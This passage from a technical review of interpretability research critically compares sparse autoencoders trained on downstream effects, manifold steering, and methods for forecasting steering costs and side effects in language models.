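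The researchers then replaced each probe with one fitted to the measured effects of steering other behaviours. On steered behaviours that the new probes had not seen, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70, about twice what the original probes achieved with either the map or the real changes. The correlation fell to 0.16–0.23 when they shuffled which effects belonged to which steered behaviour, so the new probes had learned more than which behaviours usually change. This is evidence for the fitting version of the claim, at least for predicting the effects of steering, because probes fitted to examples of those effects predicted them much better than probes fitted to labelled text. But collecting the examples required steering the model many times, which the forecast was supposed to avoid.

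## Sparse dictionaries trained on downstream effects

SAEs can also be trained on how their reconstructions affect later layers. The ordinary SAE loss measures only the length of the reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat h$, so it penalizes two errors of the same length equally, even if one changes the output far more than the other.

### Why errors of equal size matter differently

A small reconstruction error $e$ changes the output distribution by about $\tfrac12 e^\top G e$, where $G$ is the pullback metric used in FishBack. With the sensitivities of 100 and 1 from the earlier example, an error along the first coordinate changes the output 100 times as much as an equal error along the second, but an ordinary SAE's reconstruction loss weights the two errors equally.

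In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in GPT-2. They added random vectors to activations and recorded how much the model's prediction loss changed. A vector's length was only weakly correlated with the change in loss, and vectors of similar length could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude. The gradient of the loss gave a much better estimate, especially for small changes and at later layers. Unlike these random vectors, though, the errors of a real SAE may lie in particular directions.

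Older studies examined the errors SAEs actually make. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed its predictions more than random changes of the same length did. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) showed that the difference was no longer abnormally large when the random changes followed the natural variation of the activations, so the random changes in the first comparison were probably unusually harmless. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) studied what SAEs leave out, which they called "dark matter", and found that a linear function of the activation could predict much of it. The errors are therefore not just noise, but this doesn't show whether the model uses what is missing.

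### Training through the later layers

The most direct remedy is to replace the reconstruction error with the effect on the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put the SAE's reconstruction into the network, ran the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and trained the SAE with the loss

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

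where $y$ is the original output distribution and $\hat y$ the one that results from the reconstruction. Nothing in this loss requires $\hat h$ to resemble $h$. A second version adds terms for the errors at later layers.

They trained both versions and ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small, then compared three SAEs from layer 6 that did similar harm to the model's predictions:

| Training loss | Active latents per token | Latents in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
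|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later-layer terms | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With equal numbers of active latents, both end-to-end versions increased the prediction loss by less than 45% of the increase from ordinary SAEs. The end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but ordinary SAEs hardly improved with a larger dictionary or twice the data. The version with later-layer terms had automatic interpretability scores at least as good as those of ordinary SAEs.

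An SAE should do better on the quantity it was trained on, so the difference in what the latents represent is more interesting. In layer 10, the ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed away from the first principal component of the activations. The end-to-end SAE with later-layer terms had only two latents in that region. At every position except the first, Braun and colleagues replaced the activations' value along the first principal component with its value from other text. This changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the first 30 principal components, so the ordinary SAE had accurately reproduced a value that had little effect on the output.

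This is a real example of an SAE describing structure the model doesn't use, as the proponents claim. But a researcher could have dealt with this particular direction without $g$ by removing the first principal component before training, as Delisle and Tan did.

The ordinary SAE in layer 6 also made finer distinctions than the end-to-end SAE. It had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the corresponding end-to-end latents fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts. If the later layers treat these uses alike, the coarser latents describe the model better, but they would be less useful for detecting one of the phrases.

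Network B from the earlier example is an extreme case, because its activations are $(s+n,\;n)$ but it outputs only $n$. End-to-end training does not reward an SAE for keeping $s$ there. This helps in explaining the output, but a probe for $s$ that used the SAE's latents would fail, while an ordinary probe would be exact. Whether end-to-end training would help with a task such as detecting harmful intent therefore depends on whether the model uses the concept. Braun and colleagues measured output loss, sparsity and interpretability, but did not test detection on new data, steering towards a concept or removing one.

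### The same output by a different route

An SAE trained only to match the model's output might do so through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the next layer copies two coordinates and the output adds them. The activation $(1, 0)$ gives an output of 1, but so does the reconstruction $(0, 1)$. The end-to-end loss would be as low as for a perfect reconstruction, but anyone studying the SAE would wrongly conclude that the information was in the second coordinate.

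Something like this happened in GPT-2, where SAEs trained on the output alone had much larger errors at all later layers than ordinary SAEs that degraded the predictions about as much. Two training runs from different random starts also learned quite different latents, so many dictionaries must produce nearly the same output.

Part of the error was just a difference in scale. In layer 6, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original activations (ignoring the first position), compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. GPT-2 rescales activations before its layers use them, so much of this shrinkage doesn't affect the output. Correcting for scale reduced the errors, but the end-to-end SAE remained clearly worse at later layers.

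To discourage such detours, Braun and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the activations after the cut:

$$L_{\text{later}} = \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat h^{(k)} - h^{(k)}\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $l$ is the layer with the SAE and $L$ the number of layers. In the small example, the activations at the next layer would be $(0, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, a squared error of 2. With this term, the errors at later layers became almost the same as for ordinary SAEs, and different random starts led to similar latents. The SAEs still needed about as few active latents for a given output loss.

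The penalty compares activations, so it can't detect a difference that disappears before the first comparison. For example, if the next layer added the two coordinates together, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ would produce the same activations from then on.

The extra terms also bring back some of the original problem. Information the model doesn't use stays in the residual stream, so an SAE that leaves it out is penalized for errors at every later layer. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the terms may encourage less important features. The weight $\beta$ has to balance the two risks. They used 2.5 in layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 in layer 10, and didn't explore other settings much.

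End-to-end latents may also not be good for steering. Olmo and colleagues note that these latents seem to influence the output less than ordinary latents do. They cite Lee and Heimersheim's hypothesis that end-to-end SAEs achieve their low loss by using parts of activation space where the model's activations don't normally fall.

### Using gradients to choose the active latents

Olmo and colleagues keep the ordinary reconstruction loss and change which latents the SAE may use. Where a TopK SAE ranks latents by strength alone, their Gradient SAE ranks latent $j$ by

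$$z_j\left(1 + \beta\,\big|d_j^\top \nabla_h \mathcal{L}\big|\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction loss, $d_j$ the latent's decoder direction and $\beta$ a constant. The second factor is large for directions in which a small change to the activation would greatly change the loss. Suppose one latent has a strength of 3 and a sensitivity of 0.01, another has a strength of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, and $\beta = 10$. Their ranks are $3 \times 1.1 = 3.3$ and $1 \times 6 = 6$, so the weaker latent is kept first. Only the latents that are kept receive training updates, which pushes the dictionary towards influential directions.

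In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, Gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as other SAEs and harmed the model's predictions slightly less. The comparison may favour them a little, because their latents are selected using the gradient of the prediction loss, which depends on the actual next word and so carries some information about the right answer. The latents are also awkward to use in a detector, because encoding an activation, as defined here, requires the next word and a backward pass through the later layers.

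The larger gain was in steering. Olmo and colleagues pushed the activation along a latent's decoder direction and measured how much probability moved to the tokens that the direction favours when fed straight into the unembedding. The average increase for the Gradient SAE's latents was more than five times that for TopK latents, and less probability went to other tokens. The strongest latents in the two SAEs had about equal effects, but the averages differed because fewer of the Gradient SAE's latents had no effect.

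This is encouraging, but the test derives each target from the latent itself. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs a latent for that concept, and Arad and colleagues' output score can already filter out weak latents from an ordinary SAE. Precision was also modest for the one concept shown in detail. Steering with the layer 5 latent for "AI" added an average of 0.73 in total probability to tokens other than its ten associated tokens, compared with 0.90 for the TopK latent.

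### Predicting the next layer's latents

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train dictionaries to predict downstream effects one layer at a time. The dictionary for layer $t$ encodes the activation entering that layer and decodes it into a prediction of the activation leaving it. In the first phase of training, each dictionary learns to predict the next activation with 64 active latents, except the last, which learns to predict the model's output distribution.

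The second phase allows only 32 active latents and works backwards from the output. The last dictionary is again trained on the output distribution and then frozen. The one before it learns to make predictions that the last dictionary will encode correctly, and so on down to the first layer. If $\hat z^{(t+1)}$ is the next dictionary's encoding of the predicted activation, and $z^{(t+1)}$ its encoding of the real one, the loss is

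$$L^{(t)} = \lVert \hat z^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)}\rVert_2^2 .$$

An error that doesn't change the next layer's latents adds nothing to the training loss. The chain of dictionaries carries information about the output back to the early layers, so training the dictionaries doesn't require gradients from the whole language model. Training on GPT-2 Large took 3.2 hours, compared with 8.4 for end-to-end SAEs and 2.1 for ordinary ones.

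This partly answers the objection about different routes, since a prediction has to produce the right latents at each layer. But each dictionary predicts latents only for the same token, while a transformer also stores information at one token for use at later ones. The last dictionary has to keep only what matters for its own token's prediction, so the second phase could discard information used at later tokens, although the first phase may preserve some of it. The end-to-end loss avoids this problem because it also compares the model's predictions for later tokens.

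Kaneko and colleagues tested steering as well as output loss, on eight models of up to about 2 billion parameters. They steered towards positive or negative sentiment and towards correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They set the strength for each method so that steering changed the output distribution by the same amount. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

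| Method | Output KL from reconstruction | Sentiment shift | Truthfulness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.293 |
| TopK SAE | 0.081 | 0.162 | 0.352 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.049 | 0.174 | 0.432 |
| Sparse-to-Sparse | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.498 |

Sparse-to-Sparse did best in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every competitor in 12. End-to-end SAEs also steered better than ordinary SAEs in all 16. This goes against the doubts about end-to-end latents, perhaps because these steering vectors combine many latents, whereas earlier tests steered with one at a time. As a control, Kaneko and colleagues kept the second phase but trained the dictionaries to predict the next activation instead of its latents. The output KL was 0.068 rather than 0.046, so extra training doesn't explain the improvement.

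The sizes of the steering effects are harder to interpret. The truthfulness gain is an improvement in accuracy "relative to" the unsteered model. A rise of 50 percentage points would be very surprising for GPT-2 Large with such a small change in its output, so the figure is more plausibly a proportional increase from a low starting point. The sentiment score averages absolute changes, so a change in the wrong direction would also raise it.

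Kaneko and colleagues also compared sparse dictionaries only with one another. They took the difference between the mean latents of, for example, positive and negative sentences, and used the decoder to turn it into a fixed vector to add at each layer. The obvious alternative is to add the difference between the mean activations, which requires no dictionary and steered better than single SAE latents in *AxBench*. Without that comparison, the results don't show that any of these dictionaries has caught up with simpler methods.

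All the steering results are also measured against a model that already runs on reconstructions at every layer. For GPT-2 Large with Sparse-to-Sparse, the reconstructions alone raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 6.8%. This loss is in addition to the side effects of steering.

### Decomposing contributions to the output

A dictionary can also be fitted to a different kind of data. CODEC, which Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, leaves the SAE's squared error in place but replaces each activation with its contribution to the output. In the simplest version, the contribution of unit $j$ to an output score $y$ is

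$$c_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}.$$

In network B, the contributions are $(0, n)$, so $s$ is gone before SAE training begins. Melander and colleagues mostly used a more careful version that averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. The contributions then add up to the change in the output score, so they all have the same units and equal errors are more nearly comparable. They used the score of the network's top predicted class as the target.

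One experiment applied CODEC to ResNet-50, an image classifier, and silenced the channels with the largest weights in the dictionary entry most correlated with each class. Silencing 2% of the channels in a layer, chosen from the two entries most correlated with "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, dictionaries of contributions identified the important channels more reliably than dictionaries of activations did.

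In a vision transformer, ViT-B, entries from the activation dictionary were more correlated with the classes than entries from the contribution dictionary, but they were a worse guide to which channels to silence. In the deeper half of the network's residual stream, silencing the channels picked out by the activation entries harmed other classes more than the intended one. Contribution entries still worked there, though less well than in ResNet-50.

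This is a test of removal, but an easy one for a method based on contributions, because the concept to remove was one of the network's own output classes. A developer who wants to remove knowledge about bioweapons from a language model has no single output score to start from. Melander and colleagues also drew the test images from the same 50,000 images they used to fit the ResNet-50 dictionaries. They compared the ablations with activation dictionaries but not with a simple ranking of channels by their average contribution to the class, so it is unclear how much the dictionary improves on using the contributions alone.

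The experiments on language models have so far measured only how long it takes to compute contributions, and did not include training a dictionary on the results. A 128-token input took about 0.7 seconds on Gemma-3n with a simple method and 8 seconds with the more careful one.

A contribution dictionary also has no decoder directions for activations. Its entries represent how groups of units affected the output, so a researcher can use them to choose units to silence but can't add an entry to the residual stream as a steering vector.

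### Do centroids contain information about later layers?

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, also suggest that probes and SAEs may fail in later use because they ignore the later layers. Their alternative is to fit the same tools to *centroids*. For any part of a network with Jacobian $J$, the centroid at a given input is

$$\mu = J^\top \mathbf{1},$$

the sum of the gradients of all that part's outputs. A network with ReLUs applies a different linear rule in each region of its input space, and the centroid summarises the rule in force.

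Whether a centroid contains information about the later layers depends on which part of the network $J$ covers. Walker and colleagues ran an experiment in which $J$ covered everything after the activation. They coloured the images in FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and varied how closely the colours matched the clothing labels. They trained networks to classify the clothes, then trained linear probes to read the colour. Probes on activations could read the colour even when it was unrelated to the task, while probes on centroids could read it only to the extent that it was related to the label.

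A method that finds only what the model uses should behave this way, but the result has another possible explanation. When colour and label match perfectly, a probe can predict the colour correctly from the type of clothing, so its accuracy would rise with the correlation even if the network ignored colour. Editing the colour and checking whether the classifier's answer changes would distinguish between these explanations.

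Centroids can also leave out information that the model uses, because a concept appears in a centroid only if it changes the rule that the later layers apply. In network B, the gradient of the output is $(0, 1)$ for every input, so the centroid never changes. As intended, no probe could read $s$ from it, but the same is true of $n$, which is the network's entire output.

The other experiments used much less of the later computation. Walker and colleagues trained SAEs on centroids from the last MLP block (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) of DINOv2, a vision model. Linear probes on the resulting latents classified held-out images better than probes on the latents of an ordinary SAE. However, the held-out images came from the same dataset, so the experiment didn't test the probes on out-of-distribution data.

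Their test on Llama-3.1-8B did use new data. They computed a difference-of-means probe from texts labelled by whether the model would consider the last token likely, then used it to separate true statements from false ones. Centroid probes transferred better than activation probes across these datasets. The centroids came from a single MLP block in layer 12, so they contained no information about how the remaining layers used its output. The training labels also marked likelihood rather than truth, so a probe that transfers well may still be detecting how plausible a statement sounds. Extracting the centroids took 2,329 seconds, compared with 470 for the activations.

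## How far the activations alone can go

Haufe's correction can repair probe failures using only the probe and the activations, which is surprising if probes and SAEs fail because they ignore $g$. Several papers from 2026 report other repairs, which steer along the curves that activations form, choose SAE latents using better labels, or forecast how a latent will behave before anyone steers with it. Most of these methods use $g$ at some point, so it matters where they use it.

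### Steering along a curve

Adding a vector to an activation moves it in a straight line, which may be the wrong route if a concept's values lie on a curve. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Halfway along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre. A linear readout would favour Wednesday and Thursday less than a quarter as strongly there as at the point on the circle midway between those two days. An ordinary question about days would probably never produce such an activation. Moving the activation around the circle avoids this problem, and a researcher can find the circle without knowing anything about $g$.

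In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about days, months, letters and ages. For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 over all the prompts for which that answer was correct. They reduced these averages to 64 principal components and fitted a smooth curve through them. For days and months, the curve closed into a loop.

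They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to every day (or month, letter or age), with one extra entry for all other tokens. They then took the square root of each probability, which turns straight-line distance into a standard distance between distributions, the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\big\rVert .$$

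Distances along the activation curve matched distances along the output curve much better than straight-line distances between activations did:

| Task | Correlation using distance along the activation curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers fitted these curves through the concepts in their known order. If the average activations for 91 ages were scattered at random in 64 dimensions, the steps from one age to the next would still be about the same length, so distance along the curve would be roughly proportional to the difference in age. If the steps along the output curve were also about equal, the correlation would be close to 1. Straight-line distance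 would be almost unrelated to the difference in age, so a large gap between the two columns doesn't prove that the curve has a meaningful shape. The results for days and months are stronger evidence, because there the researchers took the order from the activations' positions around the loop.

### Following the curve, and finding it from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model by moving the activation through 50 points from one concept's average to another's and running the remaining layers at each point. Along the curve, probability passed through neighbouring values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but along the straight line it jumped between distant values. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens together sometimes had more probability than any single day or month.

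They measured the distance from each output distribution $p$ to the nearest distribution $q$ on the output curve as $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, which is zero when the two are identical. Adding up this distance over the path gives a total deviation from the model's natural outputs.

They also ran the test in reverse. They picked a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. If the activation curve matters to the later layers, the search should bend the line towards it. The last two columns give an R² for how closely the path they found, and a plain straight line, followed the activation curve:

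| Task | Deviation, steering along the curve | Deviation, steering straight | R², path found from outputs | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve cut the deviation by an average factor of 2.8 compared with steering along a straight line. Both routes came from the same activations and correct answers, and neither used $g$, so knowledge of $g$ can't explain the difference. This suggests that straight-line steering did worse because it assumed the wrong shape.

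Part of the advantage, however, comes from how the curve is constructed. It passes exactly through the average activation for every concept, so a path from Tuesday to Friday goes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, where the model should naturally give those answers. Some of the gap may also come from how much of the activation each method replaced. Straight-line steering overwrote all of it, while curve steering changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation.

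It also isn't obvious that an edit should follow the curve. Park and colleagues wanted an edit to leave all other words alone, so by their standard, a jump from Tuesday to Friday that leaves the probabilities of Wednesday and Thursday unchanged is ideal. Wurgaft and colleagues consider the same jump a fault, because the model never naturally splits its probability between Tuesday and Friday. The extra probability on unrelated tokens is bad by either standard.

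The reverse test is better evidence, because the search could have settled on any activations that produced the right outputs. However, two choices made a good match easier to get. The researchers confined the search to 32 principal components, which are directions in which the activations naturally vary a lot, and they measured the match with an R² that ignores departures from the curve in directions where the curve itself barely extends. In the test on ages, the path followed the curve only loosely.

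### Why the curve can't be enough in every network

Wurgaft and colleagues describe each way of steering as a choice of metric, with the best path being the shortest under that metric. Steering along the curve corresponds to

$$G_E(h) = \frac{1}{\alpha\,e^{-E(h)} + \beta}\; I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, and $e^{-E(h)}$ is large where activations are common. Crossing a region with few activations is therefore expensive. Under the pullback metric, by contrast, a movement is expensive if it changes the output. The reverse test in effect asks whether the two metrics favour the same paths.

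They can't do so in every network. Networks A and B have identical activations, $(s+n,\;n)$, so $G_E$ is the same for both. But changing the first coordinate affects only A's output, so their pullback metrics differ. In B, a search for activations with a given output would therefore leave the first coordinate on the straight line where it started. The search in Llama bent towards the natural curve, which suggests that Llama resembles A more than B on these tasks.

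The formula also shows that $G_E$ treats all directions alike at any single activation, so it gives no basis for choosing one direction over another in a small edit. FishBack's correction for small edits requires $g$, so this approach can't provide it.

The tasks may have made agreement between activations and outputs likely. When a model is about to name a day, the activation at the last token has to determine which day, and the output is a distribution over those same days, so both vary with the same quantity. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, which limits how much $g$ can rearrange the activations. Refusal or sycophancy would be a harder test, because no list of output tokens corresponds to degrees of sycophancy. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested such concepts, and that their method relies on knowing in advance how a concept's values relate to one another.

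For the grid task, the researchers assigned arbitrary nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a long random walk across it as a list of nouns. The model had to predict the next noun, which was always on a neighbouring square. They fitted a surface to the activations, and moving along one of its two coordinates changed the model's apparent vertical position but barely changed its horizontal position. Straight-line steering again produced jumps. The model had to learn this layout from the prompt, so the agreement between activations and outputs doesn't depend on familiar concepts such as weekdays. But the outputs still cover the same squares as the activations.

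A second extension used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with only 0.06 for straight-line distances. This comparison is weak evidence about $g$, because the "output" was a distribution over car positions that the researchers calculated from the activation's distances to the average activation for each position. The predicted frames are better evidence. Along the activation curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill, while along the straight line it blurred and then jumped to its destination.

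None of these experiments fixed a case where steering had failed to reach its target. Both routes end at the average activation for the target concept, so the experiments only test what happens along the way. Improving the route to a known endpoint doesn't directly address the poor steering of probe vectors in *AxBench*.

### Choosing SAE latents with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen address the *AxBench* result more directly, arguing that SAEs steered badly there partly because the benchmark took its concepts from unreliable automatic labels. They instead label latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball".

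For each latent, they computed the fraction of each post's tokens on which it fired, and predicted that a tag applied to the post if this fraction passed a threshold. They scored every latent-tag pair by how well these predictions matched the users' tags, adjusting for how common the tag was. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score (Arad and colleagues' measure of whether strengthening a latent makes the model produce the expected tokens), and kept the 50 best pairs.

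They steered Gemma-2-9B's chat model with these latents at layers 17 and 32. With tags from several of the 11 forums, the latents scored below prompting but about as well as the *AxBench* reference for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small trained matrices to a model's weights. In one example, they strengthened an "alcohol" latent and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised drinking responsibly, which earned full marks for following the instruction and including the concept.

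The method differs from the original SAE test in three ways, and two of them use $g$. Computing the output score requires running the later layers. So does setting the strength, because Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 answers at each of 20 strengths for every latent and picked the strength using a language model's ratings. The third difference, matching latents to tags, requires only activations and labels.

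Removing the output score made steering only modestly worse. This surprised the researchers because the score was the only part of the selection that measured whether a latent affects the output. In another comparison, they gave both the selected latents and randomly chosen ones their original automatic labels. The selected latents steered better even without the output score, so some of the gain came from choosing better latents, not just from describing them better.

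Tuning the strength doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. As a control, the researchers steered with 100 random latents under their original labels and got scores close to the published ones, presumably with the same tuning. *AxBench* also chose a strength for each concept, though the researchers describe it as using one strength for all latents, so the two procedures were probably more alike than they suggest. In any case, tuning sets only one number per latent and can't change the latent's direction.

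The later layers also had an indirect influence, because Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the settings of their matching rule according to how well the resulting latents steered. They tuned them only at layer 32 and with seven of the forums, so layer 17 gives a fairer test of a rule chosen in advance.

Wu and colleagues had already tried choosing latents by how well they detected a concept, and steering did not improve. The outcomes probably differ because Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first and then looked for the best latent for each. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the pairings and kept the 50 best, which drops every concept without a good latent. Their concepts were also simpler, and prompting scored higher on them than on the original ones. Comparing these latents with a LoRA score from other concepts therefore favors the SAEs. The result shows that activations and labels can identify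 *some* latents that steer well, but there may be no such latent for the particular concept a researcher has in mind.

In networks A and B, this matching rule would choose the same latent for $s$, but that latent would steer only A. The rule's success in Gemma suggests that latents which closely track a popular topic are usually ones the later layers respond to. That may not hold everywhere, since the researchers could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs. They don't establish whether the model, the SAEs or the settings were responsible.

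### Forecasting how hard a latent is to steer

If activations reveal something about how the later layers use a latent, we should be able to predict the effects of steering before trying it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the smallest push along a latent's decoder direction that would raise a model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points.

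The two main predictors use only the SAE's decoder. One is the cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its closest neighbour. The other, neighbour density, is the average similarity to the 50 closest neighbours. The idea is that adding a direction $d_f$ with strength $\alpha$ also moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along any neighbouring direction whose cosine similarity with $d_f$ is $c$. If the neighbours also promote refusal, a smaller $\alpha$ is enough to produce it.

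The rank correlations between density and cost were mostly negative, as this idea predicts. These figures leave out latents that never reached the threshold:

| Model | Layer | Rank correlation between density and steering cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | −0.13, not significant |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | −0.33 |
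| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | about 0 |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 30% of the variance in the rankings. The predictors separated latents that need a low strength from those that need a high one with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.82, but explained almost none of the variation in the strengths themselves. They could therefore help a researcher decide which latents to try first, but not what strength to use.

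On Qwen3-8B, the relationship reversed when Khan and colleagues included the latents that never reached the threshold. Latents with denser neighbourhoods were then harder to steer (correlation about +0.28). The researchers describe this as predicting whether a latent is steerable at all, but applying the rule learned from Gemma to Qwen would select the wrong latents.

In one comparison, a geometric measure, density, correlated more strongly with cost than a steering test that runs the whole network. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, density had a correlation of −0.44 with cost. The test steered each latent once at low strength and measured the change in refusals, which had a correlation of −0.34. Such weak steering may have changed too few answers to give a clear signal.

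However, the forecasts also relied on the model's outputs to choose latents. Khan and colleagues first selected latents that fired more on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then discarded those that barely changed the output when clamped. This second filter uses $g$, and it removes latents that would expose the problem in network B, where a direction is easy to find but has no effect. The filter made no difference for Llama, where all 300 candidates passed, but Llama's correlations were among the weakest. The geometry therefore predicts how much strength an influential latent needs, but there is much less evidence that it distinguishes influential latents from inert ones.

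### Forecasting side effects

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested how clean the effects of steering are by adding the decoder directions of 300 latents, one at a time, in each of four models. He measured *stability* and *collateral* across many contexts. Stability is the average cosine similarity between each change in the logits and the mean change, so it is high when a latent has nearly the same effect in every context. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer's SAE whose activations change by more than a small threshold.

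He then fitted regressions to predict these quantities for latents left out of the fitting. Some predictors described the SAE's geometry, such as how crowded a decoder direction is and how long the encoder vector is. Others described how often a latent fires and which latents fire with it. None of these use output weights. The *direct-logit* predictors do, because they multiply the decoder direction by the unembedding. The full set in this table includes them but leaves out how strongly each latent fires:

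| Model | Stability, geometry only | Stability, full set | Collateral, geometry only | Collateral, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The figures are rank correlations between predicted and measured values. In GPT-2, the geometric predictors did nearly as well as the full set. In Pythia, they were almost useless for predicting collateral, while the direct-logit predictors, which use the output weights, reached 0.59 on their own. The direct-logit predictors barely predicted collateral in GPT-2 and Gemma. It is hard to see how a researcher could know beforehand whether a model's output weights will be needed.

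Duan also used the forecasts to pick latents, then tested the picks on new text. In GPT-2, with geometry alone, the latents he expected to be clean had a stability of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for those he expected to be messy. They also had less collateral, meaning they moved fewer other latents per unit of effect. (For this test, he ignored the sign of each cosine.) In Pythia, the selection clearly improved only stability. In Llama, it improved only collateral, which fell from 0.28 to 0.21. The Llama latents he expected to be clean had a stability of just 0.22, so their effects still varied a great deal from one context to the next, as Hoang and colleagues also found for many latents in Gemma.

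A clean latent isn't necessarily useful. The experiment didn't test whether any latent steered the model towards a particular concept, and a latent can have a stable effect that nobody wants. There may also be a trade-off between how easy a latent is to steer and how clean its effects are. In GPT-2, latents with crowded decoder directions caused more collateral effects, with a correlation of 0.47. Crowding also made latents easier to steer in the refusal experiments. If the neighbours that help a latent reach its target also spread its effects, the easiest latents to steer could be the worst choices for a precise edit. Khan and colleagues raise this possibility but haven't tested it, and the two findings come from different models.

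These forecasts don't require steering the latent in question, but they do require steering others, because Duan fitted each regression to measured effects in the same model. The training data therefore already contained information about $g$. The best single predictor also varied by model. It was crowding in GPT-2, the length of the encoder vector in Gemma, and the direct-logit predictors for collateral in Pythia and Llama, so a researcher can't safely fit the regression once and apply it to every model. Networks A and B are the extreme case, since an SAE would have identical geometry in both and any forecast from that geometry would be the same. Steering a sample of latents in each network would reveal the difference.
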